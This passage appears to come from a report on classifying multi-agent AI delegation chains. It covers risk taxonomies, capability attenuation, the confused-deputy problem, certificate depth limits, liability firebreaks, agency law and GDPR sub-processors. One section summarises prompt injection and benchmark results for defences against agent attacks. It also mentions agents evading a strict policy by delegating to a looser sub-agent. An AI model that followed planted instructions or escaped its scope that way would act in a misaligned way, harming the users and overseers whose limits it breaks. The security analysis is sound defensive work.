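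### Whether reach and autonomy already capture the risk

A dimension can also be redundant in practice, if the existing ones already lead users to the same decision. Liu and colleagues' scheme is the best test of this because it ends in a decision. An agent is placed in the highest of three risk tiers if it scores 3 on any dimension. Ana's assistant scores 3 for reach because it sends work to a travel agency, which counts as access to third-party systems. That already puts it in the top tier, so adding a column for crossings could not move it higher. Ben's chain scores 2 for reach because it reaches several systems inside one company. Reach therefore separates two chains that look the same on layout, roles and autonomy.

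This is a good argument, but it depends on how people apply the scale. Liu and colleagues give illustrative scores for typical agents of each type, including commerce agents, which companies use for purchasing and payments. They give commerce agents a 1 for reach, which means access to a single internal system. They also give them a 1 for action authority, the score reserved for agents that only read or advise, even though they define commerce agents by their ability to carry out transactions. The scores average 1.25, none is above 2, and the agents fall in the middle tier.

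An agent that buys things usually deals with a seller outside the company, so a stricter reader of the rubric could put it in the top tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, and that added features would easily raise a commerce agent's risk. Even so, if the scale's developers can rate a purchasing agent as internal, reach may not reliably show who owns the agent at the other end.

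Reach also covers more than crossings between owners. Liu and colleagues' typical tool-using agent scores 3 because it calls outside services, which may be ordinary databases. A company whose agent looks up exchange rates would get the same reach score as a company whose agent hires another firm's agent to negotiate a contract, although only the second case involves a handoff. The scheme has a checklist for external integration and coordination between agents, but the answers affect only the recommended controls, not the tier. Liu and colleagues designed the framework for agents that an organisation creates internally, and they leave multi-agent systems and external exposure to later versions.

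Autonomy is a weaker substitute, particularly for depth, because it describes how much one agent may do without asking. Ten agents can form a long chain even if each has a narrow job and needs approval to spend anything, while a very autonomous agent may do all the work itself. Zhu and Cai also warn against ranking systems on a single ladder of autonomy, because doing so hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk.

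Zhu and Cai's three dimensions would not separate Ana's chain from Ben's. Both chains can book a room up to the same limit, might keep their credentials for the same length of time, and affect a live service. Zhu and Cai describe a configured system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is a model, H is the surrounding software, E is an environment, and U is the one user or institution that delegates authority. A hired agent could be treated as part of the environment, with its own description and a different U, which would account for ownership without a fourth dimension. They come close to doing this when they discuss safeguards. For work delegated to another agent or a person, they list the contractor's competence, incentives and private actions among the things the delegator cannot see.

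The task characteristics in Tomašev and colleagues are perhaps the most promising substitutes. If Ana wants to know how worried to be, learning that a payment is irreversible seems more useful than learning that it took three handoffs. Criticality would also separate the insurer's claim from the weather query by what is at stake. Someone who could record only two things about a delegated task might sensibly choose reversibility and criticality.

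But these are characteristics of the task, and Ana and Ben delegated the same task. Verifiability, for example, is the difficulty and cost of checking the outcome, and both are lower for the tour operator than for Ana. The monitoring axis records when someone checks, but not who is allowed to. An assessor could score verifiability separately for each party, so that the scores would reflect a change of owner. Until schemes require this, users can learn from the task characteristics how bad a failure would be, but much less about who could put it right.

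### Columns that would hardly vary

A dimension on which every system has the same value doesn't help anyone to sort them. Suppose that a share q of the systems in a collection cross between owners. The average information in a yes-or-no column for crossings is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the systems have a crossing. If one in ten does, the column carries about 0.47 bits. If one in a hundred does, it carries about 0.08, and the space might be better used for something else.

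The research literature looks more like the last case. The 2025 guide by Reid and colleagues covers only systems under one organisation. Rauba and colleagues model one delegating agent and its sub-agents without specifying owners. Many of the systems in the survey by Tran and colleagues imitate a single team, with agents acting as product manager, designer and programmer. Even competing agents tend to share an owner. In one study described in the survey, two agents manage restaurants that compete for 50 customers, but the same researchers set up both agents.

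This doesn't show that crossings are rare in use. The 2025 guide excluded them on purpose, and a researcher who wants to compare layouts has good reason to run all of the agents herself. A column that hardly varies in such a sample might vary a lot among systems that people buy. Reid and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with those of partners, customers and suppliers, but their forecast doesn't provide a value for q.

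Schemes also include things that hardly exist yet. Wissuchek and Zschech put a speculative level at the top of all eight of their dimensions, for systems with something like general intelligence, and none of the four products they scored in detail reached it on any dimension. They argue that a typology should allow for future systems. If so, it's hard to see why it should include a level that none of those products reached but leave out a feature that Ana's ordinary hotel booking would have.

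Rarity also matters less when the rare cases are serious. Peanut labels are useful even though most foods contain no peanuts. The lack of variation is a more convincing argument against exact counts. If most systems have no crossings and nearly all the rest have one or two, recording "none" or "some" would preserve most of the information in a full count.

### Schemes for designers and schemes for governance

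No scheme has to serve every purpose, and this seems the hardest argument to answer. An engineer choosing between a central controller and a layered team wants to know how each performs and what happens when an agent fails. Tran and colleagues tell her that a centralised system may collapse if its central agent does, and that a decentralised one can carry on but needs more communication. If her company owns all the agents, a column for owners won't help her choose.

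A designer might also have better uses for an extra column, such as recording the computing budget. Zhu and Cai cite a 2026 preprint in which a single agent matched or beat several multi-agent designs on multi-step reasoning questions when every design had the same reasoning budget. They note that the result is limited to the models and tasks tested. Still, a comparison that omits the computing budget may credit a layout with gains that came from using more computation, which is a more immediate problem for a designer than not knowing who owns each agent.

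Wissuchek and Zschech treat purpose the same way. They reduce their eight dimensions to two, cognitive and environmental agency, and present the shorter version as an example of how others might adapt the scheme to a particular use. An insurer or a regulator could likewise add owners to a design scheme without asking every engineer to do the same.

But this defence covers only some of the schemes in the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their characterisation is meant to help developers, policymakers and the public govern agents. Liu and colleagues name risk officers and regulators among their users, and Zhu and Cai call for research on accountability between agents. These authors can't reply that questions of responsibility belong in somebody else's scheme, so they would have to show that their own dimensions already answer those questions. In the case of Ana and Ben, only the reach dimension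 comes close.

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues shows the other side of the same trade-off. They wrote it for people who must decide which controls apply and who can operate them, and its tiers do separate Ana's chain from Ben's. But the tiers would be nearly useless for comparing designs, because a debate between two agents and a layered team of twenty would both fall under singular governance if one company ran them. The tiers also leave out depth, which gives some support for recording ownership without counting handoffs.

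## The case for limiting authority instead of counting handoffs

People who design access controls, the rules by which a computer decides who may do what, care less about how many agents a task passes through than about what the last one can do. If every handoff passes on the same authority or less, the tenth agent can do at most what the first was permitted to do, so a long chain is no more dangerous than a short one. On this view, a classification should record how much authority an agent has and what prevents it from gaining more, and can leave out the number of handoffs.

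### The confused deputy

The standard example of what goes wrong without such a rule is a "nearly true" story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the file that held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

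University of Texas lecture slides on the case, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, point out that the compiler had two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's directory because it was working for the customer, and to the billing file because it was working for the system. The check established only whether the compiler had permission, not whose permission it was using.

An agent can make the same mistake. A travel agency's agent may have permission to change every customer's booking. If Ana's sub-agent sends it the wrong booking number, a simple check of whether the agency's agent may change that booking will pass. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that every agent that acts for a chain of delegators is a potential confused deputy.

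One remedy is a *capability*, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. With capabilities, the Tymshare customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the debugging file instead of a name, and he would have had no token for the billing file to pass on. The holder of a capability can also derive a weaker one from it, but never a stronger one. Tallam describes a practical version, a credential called a macaroon. A holder can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. Ana's assistant could take a token that is good for any hotel up to €400, add "Lisbon only", and pass it on.

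### A scope that can only shrink

In *Bounded Agents* (August 2026), Xabier Muruaga, an independent researcher, expresses attenuation as a formula. Each participant in a chain has a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions it may not combine. Two scopes combine like this:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

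A permission survives only if both scopes include it, while prohibitions accumulate. The chain starts with a person, p₀. Each agent pᵢ after that has a role with a scope of its own, and the scope it works under is

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Software outside the agents does this calculation, so an agent cannot talk its way into a larger scope.

Suppose Ben's tour operator, which owns all four agents in his chain, adopts this rule. Ben allows the operator's assistant to read his calendar, search for rooms, reserve one and pay for it, with a total spending limit of €400.

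| Agent | What its role allows | What it may do for Ben | Spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Search, reserve, pay, read calendar, send email | Search, reserve, pay, read calendar | €400 |
| Search agent | Search, reserve, pay | Search, reserve, pay | €300 |
| Sales agent | Search, reserve, pay, issue refunds | Search, reserve, pay | €300 |
| Reservation agent | Reserve, pay, cancel bookings | Reserve, pay | €250 |

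The sales agent can issue refunds in its other work but not while working for Ben, because he never granted it that permission. This is how the rule protects against a confused deputy.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives

S(pₙ) = S(p₀) ⊓ S_role(p₁) ⊓ … ⊓ S_role(pₙ)

Changing the order of the roles or repeating one doesn't change the result. If the operator added a second sales agent with the same role as the first, the chain would be one handoff longer, but the reservation agent's scope would stay the same. An extra agent could remove permissions if its role were narrower, but it could never add any.

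A drawback of the rule is that agents in the middle must hold any permission the later ones need. The search agent has no reason to pay for anything, but if the operator removed payment from its role, the reservation agent couldn't pay either, because the reservation agent's scope depends on the search agent's. The operator would have to give the search agent a permission it shouldn't need, or have the assistant contact the sales agent directly.

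### Why spending has to be cumulative

Total spending can exceed the original limit even when each agent has a lower ceiling than the one before it. Suppose the assistant spends €150 of Ben's €400 on train tickets before it hands over the hotel search, leaving €250. The search agent has a ceiling of €300, and if its count starts at zero, it can spend all of that. This is €50 more than the assistant had left, and it brings the total to €450, even though both agents have obeyed their ceilings.

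The solution is for the search agent to inherit the €150 as money already spent, which leaves it €150. In general, let cᵢ be an agent's ceiling and uᵢ the spending counted against it. If cᵢ ≤ cᵢ₋₁ and uᵢ ≥ uᵢ₋₁, then

cᵢ − uᵢ ≤ cᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₋₁

so no agent has more left to spend at the handoff than the one before it. Without the second condition, this does not follow.

Muruaga's proof has the same structure, but is about damage instead of money. The system's operator gives each resource a *blast* score from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard a change is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In his illustration, a user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. An agent's *maximal blast radius* is the set of resources in its scope whose scores fit within its remaining budget. He proves that this set never grows from one agent to the next, provided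 that each agent inherits the previous agent's consumption. An attacker who takes over the fourth agent can therefore reach no more than the third agent could.

The theorem allows the set to stay the same size throughout the chain. Muruaga's default settings are stricter and multiply the ceiling by 0.7 at each step, which leaves about 34% after three steps. If the operator applied them to Ben's €400, €137 would remain. That might not pay for his room, in which case a long chain would be safe partly because it could no longer do the job.

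The theorem also compares each agent only with the one before it, so it does not by itself cover two branches that work at the same time. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang suggest that, before each purchase, the system should check the shared allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. Retries need similar care because a purchase that seemed to time out may have gone through.

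### Six ceilings, including one on depth

Anyone who expects this approach to do away with counting will find a count inside it. The delegation budget in *Bounded Agents* sets six ceilings at the start of a session, and the agents cannot renegotiate them:

- delegation depth
- cumulative blast radius
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity class of the data
- cross-domain composition
- computing cost

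The proof requires only scopes that shrink, a blast-radius ceiling that does not rise, consistent scores and cumulative consumption, so it does not depend on a depth limit. A depth limit is an additional precaution, and one reason to want it is Muruaga's observation that every handoff is another point at which an attacker might compromise the chain.

The ceiling on "cross-domain composition" probably doesn't count handoffs between owners, though the paper never defines the term. Elsewhere it uses "domain" for areas of work such as banking, travel and office tasks, each with its own list of forbidden combinations. If the word has the same meaning here, an agent that combined Ben's banking with his travel would count towards the ceiling even if one company owned everything, but the handoff from Ana's agency to her hotel would not, because both are in travel. None of the six ceilings clearly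 records a change of owner.

### How well the limits work in tests

Muruaga tested his implementation on 99 delegation chains between 2 and 8 steps long. It made the right decision every time, allowing the action in 23 chains and refusing it in 76. The chains begin with a person, so a depth of 2 in the paper may be only one handoff by the definition used here. The results are good evidence that the code follows the rule in both short and long chains, but they don't show whether agents in long chains do their work well or whether the rule covers everything that can go wrong.

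The larger tests used public collections of attacks on agents. Many of these attacks rely on *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. For the AgentDojo attacks in the table below, Muruaga assumed the attack had already taken control of the model. He inserted the harmful action himself and tested whether the software outside the model would stop it.

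| Test set | Kind of attack | Success without the limits | Success with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

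The limits worked best against attacks that need two steps, such as reading private data and then sending it to someone outside, because the software can forbid the combination. This requires a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The limits worked worst when a single permitted action was harmful in itself, which accounts for the 60.4%.

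They also interfered with legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving approval. With simulated approval, the completion rate didn't fall for travel tasks, but it fell by 13 points for tasks in the workplace chat program Slack.

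These results are a good argument for limiting what agents may do. They are weaker evidence on whether chain length is harmless, because only the 99 scenarios tested chains. Muruaga also notes that all the tests are synthetic and that he has no data from systems in real use.

Other designs apply the same principle inside a company. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that narrows an agent's tools, budget and memory access at each handoff, and passes on any requirement for human approval. One aim is to stop an agent from getting round a strict policy by handing the job to a sub-agent with a looser one. The system intervened in 94.8% of policy violations, while agents completed 86.9% of tasks.

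### Six types of delegation

*Overlaying Governance* (June 2026), by Ibrahim and Li of Huawei, treats the length of the chain as one possible condition among several. They distinguish six types of delegation:

- *Full delegation* lets an agent do whatever the delegator can.
- *Scoped delegation* covers only some actions or resources, such as hotel bookings but not flights.
- *Conditional delegation* applies only in certain circumstances, for example while the agent is inside a company's network.
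- *Temporal delegation* is a conditional delegation with a time limit.
- *Group delegation* needs the agreement of several principals, as when two of Ana's relatives both have to approve a family trip.
- *Depth-bounded delegation* can be passed on at most K times. If Ana set K = 1, her assistant could delegate to the search sub-agent, but the sub-agent could not delegate to the agency.

A user can combine the types, so Ana might give her assistant a scoped delegation that also expires at midnight. Only the last type refers to the length of the chain. Ibrahim and Li call it optional and leave it out of their core model, though they explain how to add it for a small K.

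Under their main theorem, an agent can have a permission only if a person has the same permission, an unbroken series of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent is working in a session that covers the resource. The series can be any length. If a delegation in the middle expires, every agent that depended on it loses access.

This is a weaker guarantee than the one in *Bounded Agents*. It prevents any agent from exceeding the authority of the person who started the chain, but it allows each agent to pass on all of its authority, which would leave the last agent as powerful as the first. Ibrahim and Li leave each field to decide what counts as a narrower scope, and list a formal treatment of attenuation as future work. Both theorems support the claim that extra handoffs cannot create authority, but only Muruaga's requires an agent's authority to stay within that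 of the agent before it.

### An older dispute about limiting depth

Designers of digital certificates argued about the same question in the 1990s. A certificate is a signed statement about a cryptographic key, for example that whoever holds the key may read a certain file. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999), which the internet's standards body published as RFC 2693, describes a system in which the holder of a permission can pass it on by signing another certificate. When two certificates form a chain, the resulting permission covers only what both certificates allow, which is another example of attenuation.

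The group that designed SPKI split into three camps over how to control further delegation. The first wanted no control, because a holder who wasn't allowed to delegate could lend out the private key or set up a service that signed requests for other people. This camp argued that a ban wouldn't work and might encourage people to be careless with their keys.

The second camp wanted a yes-or-no setting. Their example was the US Commerce Department, which might let manufacturers declare their own encryption products exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not let one manufacturer pass the permission to another.

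The third camp wanted a numeric limit on how many levels deep a permission could be delegated. This was the original design, but the group eventually chose a yes-or-no setting instead. Nobody could predict the right number, because a holder might always need one more level, for instance to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also does little to control the total number of holders if each can delegate to as many others as it likes. If one holder delegates to ten others and each of those delegates to ten more, there are 110 new holders at a depth of two, whereas a single chain with a depth of five adds five.

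By contrast, X.509, the certificate standard that browsers use to check websites, allows a numeric limit on delegation. A certification authority vouches for the keys of others and can also certify another authority. Microsoft's *Basic constraints* explains that the parent authority may want to control whether the new one can certify further authorities, which it can do by setting a maximum path length. An authority with a path length of zero can certify websites but not other authorities.

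The standard does not count certificates that a certificate authority issues to itself, though, which it might do when it changes keys (blaufish, 2025, *path length constraint*). The count is therefore somewhat closer to the number of times that authority passes to someone else than to the number of certificates in the chain.

The two standards probably differ on limiting chain length because they pass on different things. An extra level of delegation can narrow an SPKI permission but never widen it. An X.509 authority passes on the power to vouch for others, and the next authority may be able to vouch for just as much unless the certificate adds other restrictions. A length limit is more useful when nothing else narrows what is passed on. Hierarchies of certification authorities also tend to be planned in advance, which makes the right limit easier to predict.

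Agents look more like the SPKI case in both respects. Attenuation is available, and their chains are hard to predict because, as Zhou and Zhang note, an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. A low ceiling on depth may stop Ben's assistant from using a specialist it later needs, while a high one may never have any effect. The argument for no control applies to agents too. If a sales agent is not allowed to delegate, it can still consult another agent informally and send that agent's request under its own name, so the ceiling would hide the handoff instead of preventing it.

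The SPKI group's choice suggests recording whether an agent may delegate further, which is easier to know in advance than how many times it will. There may also be reasons to stop a chain that are unrelated to its length. In the Commerce Department example, the department wanted an agreement with whoever used the permission.

### Where the argument stops

Attenuation limits what an agent may do, but a permitted action can still be the wrong one. Ben's reservation agent is allowed to reserve a room and pay up to its ceiling. If it books a non-refundable room after he asked for free cancellation, it has still stayed within its scope. Muruaga says his design does not try to stop an agent from making a poor choice among permitted actions.

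The operator could treat "reserve a non-refundable room" as a separate type of action and withhold permission for it. This would work for conditions that somebody anticipated and wrote into the scope. Zhou and Zhang describe how such conditions can get lost when a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to one person, but the system turns this into a general permission to send email. Every later check can then be correct and still allow the agent to send something else to someone else. Attenuation can preserve only the limits already in the scope. Small misreadings could therefore still accumulate over several handoffs, although a spending ceiling limits what they can cost.

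The guarantees also depend on enforcement that covers the whole chain. In *Bounded Agents*, every action passes through a gateway that holds the session's scope and budget, and the proof assumes one infrastructure scores resources consistently for all the agents. *Overlaying Governance* assumes a centralised trust domain, so in practice the same authorization service governs every agent. Tripathi and colleagues write about a company's own platform. Ben's tour operator can meet these conditions because it owns all four of his agents and can make each of them use its gateway.

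Ana's assistant has no such power over the hotel's agent, and a credential it sends to another company helps only if that company checks and respects it. The formula also fits her chain less well, because Ana never had permission to change the hotel's room inventory. An intersection that started with her permissions would leave the hotel's agent unable to reserve anything. The hotel has to supply that permission, so its agent has two sources of authority, like the compiler at Tymshare. Someone who accepts the case for attenuation can reasonably ignore the three handoffs in Ben's chain, but would still want to know about the two points in Ana's where a different company takes over enforcement.

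## The case for making each owner answer for the agents it engages

Ana cannot control the hotel's agent, but she may not need to if a company she dealt with has to compensate her when the hotel gets something wrong. This arrangement is common. Someone who pays a builder for a new kitchen can complain to the builder about the wiring, even if the builder hired an electrician who sent an apprentice she has never heard of. Similarly, each agent's owner would answer to its customer for any work it passes on, so responsibility would pass back up the chain one contract at a time. A classification would then need to record who answers to the customer and for how much, and could leave the number of handoffs to the suppliers.

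### B checks C and answers to A

Tomašev and colleagues describe how this could work when A delegates a job to B and B delegates part of it to C. A has no contract with C, so B has to check C's work and answer to A for it. If C's failure causes A a loss, A claims from B and B claims from C, each under their own agreement. B is accountable for the whole job it accepted, so it cannot avoid A's claim by blaming C.

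B monitors C and writes a short report, which might include C's quality score of 0.87 for its finished part and the computing time it used. B signs the report cryptographically, which shows who sent it and that nobody has altered it since, and includes it in its updates to A. Signed statements like this are called *attestations*. When B delivers the finished work, it also hands over the attestations it has collected, including C's. A then checks B's work and whether B properly verified C's. In a longer chain, each company does the same with the next.

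An attestation gives A evidence to use in a dispute, but it may be false. If the hotel's agent has misunderstood "free cancellation", it will sign a false attestation without realising it, and the agency may unknowingly pass it on. B also has a motive to report favourably on C, since B gets paid when the work passes. Tomašev and colleagues accept that A has to trust B's ability to check, and suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. This would help, but a certificate issued months earlier is weak evidence that B checked a particular job properly.

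They also propose financial incentives. The contractor puts money into escrow before it starts, and neither side can take it until the agreed conditions hold. The work counts as successful unless the customer objects within a set period and puts up a matching sum. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides it. If an error turns up after the period ends, the contractor gets a lower reputation score but may owe nothing. That would leave many travellers poorly protected. Ana, for example, might book in January and learn only in May that she can't cancel. An ordinary contract that lets her claim later could protect her better than the escrow.

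### Accept the liability or stop and ask

It is unreasonable to expect a person to audit a company several handoffs away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest preventing what they call an "accountability vacuum" with *liability firebreaks*, points set by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against the later agents. Agents have no money of their own, so in practice the owner would have to accept the liability.

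Suppose the agency's contract puts a firebreak before any payment. Before its agent lets the hotel's agent charge Ana's card, the agency must either promise to refund her if the hotel fails or ask her whether to go ahead. If it promises the refund, she doesn't have to find out whether the hotel handles its own bookings or pays another company to do it.

A firebreak is less useful at the start of the chain. In the paper's example, the first agent is the user's personal assistant. Ana owns hers, so if its owner accepted all the liability, she would be insuring herself. Someone else would have to accept it, such as the assistant's supplier, and suppliers may refuse. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The first firebreak that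 helps Ana is therefore probably at the agency, where her task first changes owner. Each company still has to know which of its handoffs go to an outside agent, or it won't know when it is taking on someone else's risk.

Stopping to ask has a different problem, because Tomašev and colleagues do not specify who is liable after the human approves. If approval moved the risk to Ana, the agency would have a reason to ask her about everything. She could end up in a *moral crumple zone*, a term they take from Elish for the position of someone who has no real control but is there to absorb the blame. They also warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without much thought. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, and Ana's attention seems best used on those actions. The wording of the request also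 matters. Ana can make a decision when the agent asks, "You will lose the full price if you cancel. Book anyway?", but "Allow delegation to a third party?" gives her little basis for one.

### Subagents in American agency law

Legal rules for delegation existed long before people could delegate to software. In law, an *agent* is a person or company that agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. Dickinson Wright explains that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the legal rules apply to the owners of AI agents and not to the agents themselves.

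The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out these rules. Courts often follow a Restatement, though it isn't a statute. Under Section 3.15, if a travel agency agrees to arrange Ana's trip and appoints a visa firm to do the paperwork on her behalf, the visa firm is a *subagent*, and the agency remains responsible to Ana for the firm's conduct.

The agency may appoint the visa firm only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. It has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what Ana has said or done, that she wants it to appoint the firm. It has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes, from what Ana has said or done, that the agency may appoint the firm. Ana can therefore consent without naming the visa firm or even knowing about it.

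The visa firm also owes duties to Ana, because section 3.15 makes it her agent as well as the agency's. It must be loyal to her, and it may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work unless she agrees after hearing the relevant facts. The agency has the same duties if it is her legal agent, so it may not secretly accept a commission for steering her towards an unsuitable hotel. These duties address the conflict of interest in her booking without requiring anyone to count handoffs.

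But the hotel is probably not a subagent, because a hotel that sells a room acts for itself and Ana has no right to control how it does so. Some travel agencies may also act for hotels rather than travellers. Subagency suits companies that represent the customer, such as a visa firm or a buyer's broker. With ordinary suppliers, Ana has to rely on the contracts.

Subagency can also expose Ana to claims from strangers. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third parties for the sub-agent's acts. If the visa firm orders a €90 translation in Ana's name, the translator may be able to claim the money from her but not from the agency. She may also have to answer for *torts*, which are wrongs, such as negligence, that don't depend on a contract. Open Casebook's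 *Tort Liability* (2025) explains that a principal is liable if her agent acted with actual authority or if she approved the act afterwards. Ana may therefore want to limit whom the agency can appoint, even if it has promised to cover her own losses.

### Sub-processors in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has more exact rules about passing work on. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. Suppose an insurer pays an outside company to read medical bills, and that company sends the handwritten ones to a transcription firm. The insurer is the controller, the outside company is the processor, and the transcription firm is a *sub-processor*.

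Article 28(2) requires the reading company to get the insurer's written authorisation before it engages the transcription firm. The authorisation can name that firm or be general. If it is general, the reading company must tell the insurer about any planned addition or replacement so the insurer can object. Under Article 28(4), the reading company must impose the same data protection obligations on the transcription firm by contract. If the transcription firm doesn't meet them, the reading company remains fully liable to the insurer.

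Subagency and the GDPR therefore agree on who answers to the customer, but the GDPR is stricter about consent. Ana can authorise a subagent through her behaviour, while the insurer must do so in writing. This requirement could be awkward for an agent that picks a transcription firm in half a second, since the insurer can hardly object that quickly. The reading company could ask the insurer to approve a list of firms in advance and let its agent choose from it.

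The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considered longer chains in Opinion 22/2024, adopted in October 2024. It concluded that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, whatever the risk of the processing. They also have to verify that these companies offer sufficient guarantees, although the extent of the checks can vary with the risk. Controllers do not have to request every sub-processing contract routinely. When a processor proposes a sub-processor, the controller still makes the final decision to engage it and is responsible for that decision.

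So a business customer that controls personal data in the EU does need to know how long the chain is. The insurer needs the names of the companies in it even though the reading company is fully liable to it, partly because patients have a right to ask who has received their data. The Board asked only for identities, but a full list also shows how many companies there are. Ana doesn't need this information under the GDPR, which does not apply to purely personal activities like planning a holiday.

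### Who pays for a €10,000 loss

Ana is getting married in Lisbon and asks travel agency A to reserve rooms for her guests. A's agent engages the agent of room wholesaler B, and B's agent engages the agent of hotel C. C's agent releases the rooms by mistake, and Ana spends an extra €10,000 to put everyone up elsewhere. A has agreed to cover all her losses. B's contract caps its liability to A at €3,000, and C's contract caps its liability to B at €1,000.

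Ana claims €10,000 from A. A recovers €3,000 from B and bears the remaining €7,000. B recovers €1,000 from C and bears the remaining €2,000. C made the mistake but bears only €1,000.

In general, let L be the loss, and let a, b and c be the most that A, B and C owe the party that engaged them. The payments are

A pays Ana x = min(L, a)

B pays A y = min(x, b)

C pays B z = min(y, c)

so Ana bears L − x, A bears x − y, B bears y − z, and C bears z. This assumes that every company can pay, and that A and B lose only what they have to pay to the party above them.

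Ana's share depends on the size of the loss and on A's terms, but not on how many companies come after A. If the hotel had engaged a fourth company, D, whose liability was capped at €400, and D had made the mistake, C would bear €600 and D would bear €400. Nothing would change for Ana, A or B. This is the best argument for not making customers worry about how long the chain is. Once A has accepted the whole loss, any further companies only share the cost of what A can recover.

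The result is very different if A limits its own liability, as this table shows. B's cap is still €3,000 and C's is still €1,000.

| A's terms with Ana | Ana bears | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | €0 | €7,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Liability capped at €5,000 | €5,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Liability capped at €2,000 | €8,000 | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Liability excluded | €10,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

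With a cap of €2,000, A recovers everything it pays, so it loses no money when a wholesaler is careless, though its reputation may suffer. If A excludes all liability, C pays nothing either, because A has no loss to claim from B. Ana could try to sue the hotel directly, but she has no contract with it, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses without one. Consumer law may invalidate an unfair exclusion, but business customers usually have less protection and need to read the terms more carefully.

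The caps can also discourage precautions, even when Ana gets all her money back. If the hotel could have prevented the mistake by spending €1,500 on a better check, it would still have been €500 better off without the check. A bears most of the loss, so it has good reason to prevent it, but it has little influence over the hotel.

A promise of full liability is also worth only as much as A can pay. If A has €4,000 of its own and recovers €3,000 from B, Ana can get at most €7,000, so a cap further down the chain does affect her. She could ask A for proof of insurance, which would be easier than finding out about B, C and their contracts.

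### When agents choose other agents

In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume a single AI agent and an identifiable developer. If company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, perhaps nobody chose that combination. She argues this causes problems for three legal doctrines. Her argument is mostly about the developers that build agents, whereas the contractual approach starts with the owners that deploy them.

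The *component parts doctrine* in product liability divides responsibility between companies that make parts and the company that assembles them. Srinivasan says the doctrine assumes the parts are fixed beforehand. If an orchestrator chooses other agents while running, a court has to decide whether the orchestrator's developer assembled a product from parts it never specified.

One reply is that the developer decided to let the orchestrator choose, and could have limited it to vetted suppliers. A restaurant that buys whatever fish is fresh that morning still answers for the meal. Ana doesn't need the doctrine, since A promised her the rooms whichever wholesaler its agent picked. The objection is stronger for someone without a contract, who would have to show that a changing collection of online services is a product. Courts are beginning to consider such questions. Dickinson Wright mentions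 a 2025 case in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the AI chatbot company Character Technologies go forward.

Srinivasan next challenges *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs committed by their employees. She says it requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authorisation breaks when agents delegate to other companies' agents on their own. But the Restatement requires only that the employee act within the scope of employment, which includes performing assigned work. An employer can therefore be liable for a delivery driver's crash that nobody authorised.

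The doctrine fits delegation chains badly for a different reason. It applies when the employer controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done, and a travel agency has no such right over a hotel. Inside one company, the doctrine is hardly needed if the law treats an AI agent as the company's own instrument. Between companies, it usually won't apply, so an injured person must rely on a contract or show that a company was itself at fault. Srinivasan is right that employer liability won't make one owner answer for another's agent, but a contract can still do so for customers.

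Her third objection concerns joint liability, where several parties contribute to the same harm. To know what each party contributed, the victim needs records of the instructions and data passed between agents at each handoff, and Srinivasan says most multi-agent systems don't provide them. With a chain of contracts, no one has to reconstruct the whole sequence before Ana gets her money. Ana shows that the rooms weren't there, A shows what B had promised, and B shows what C had promised.

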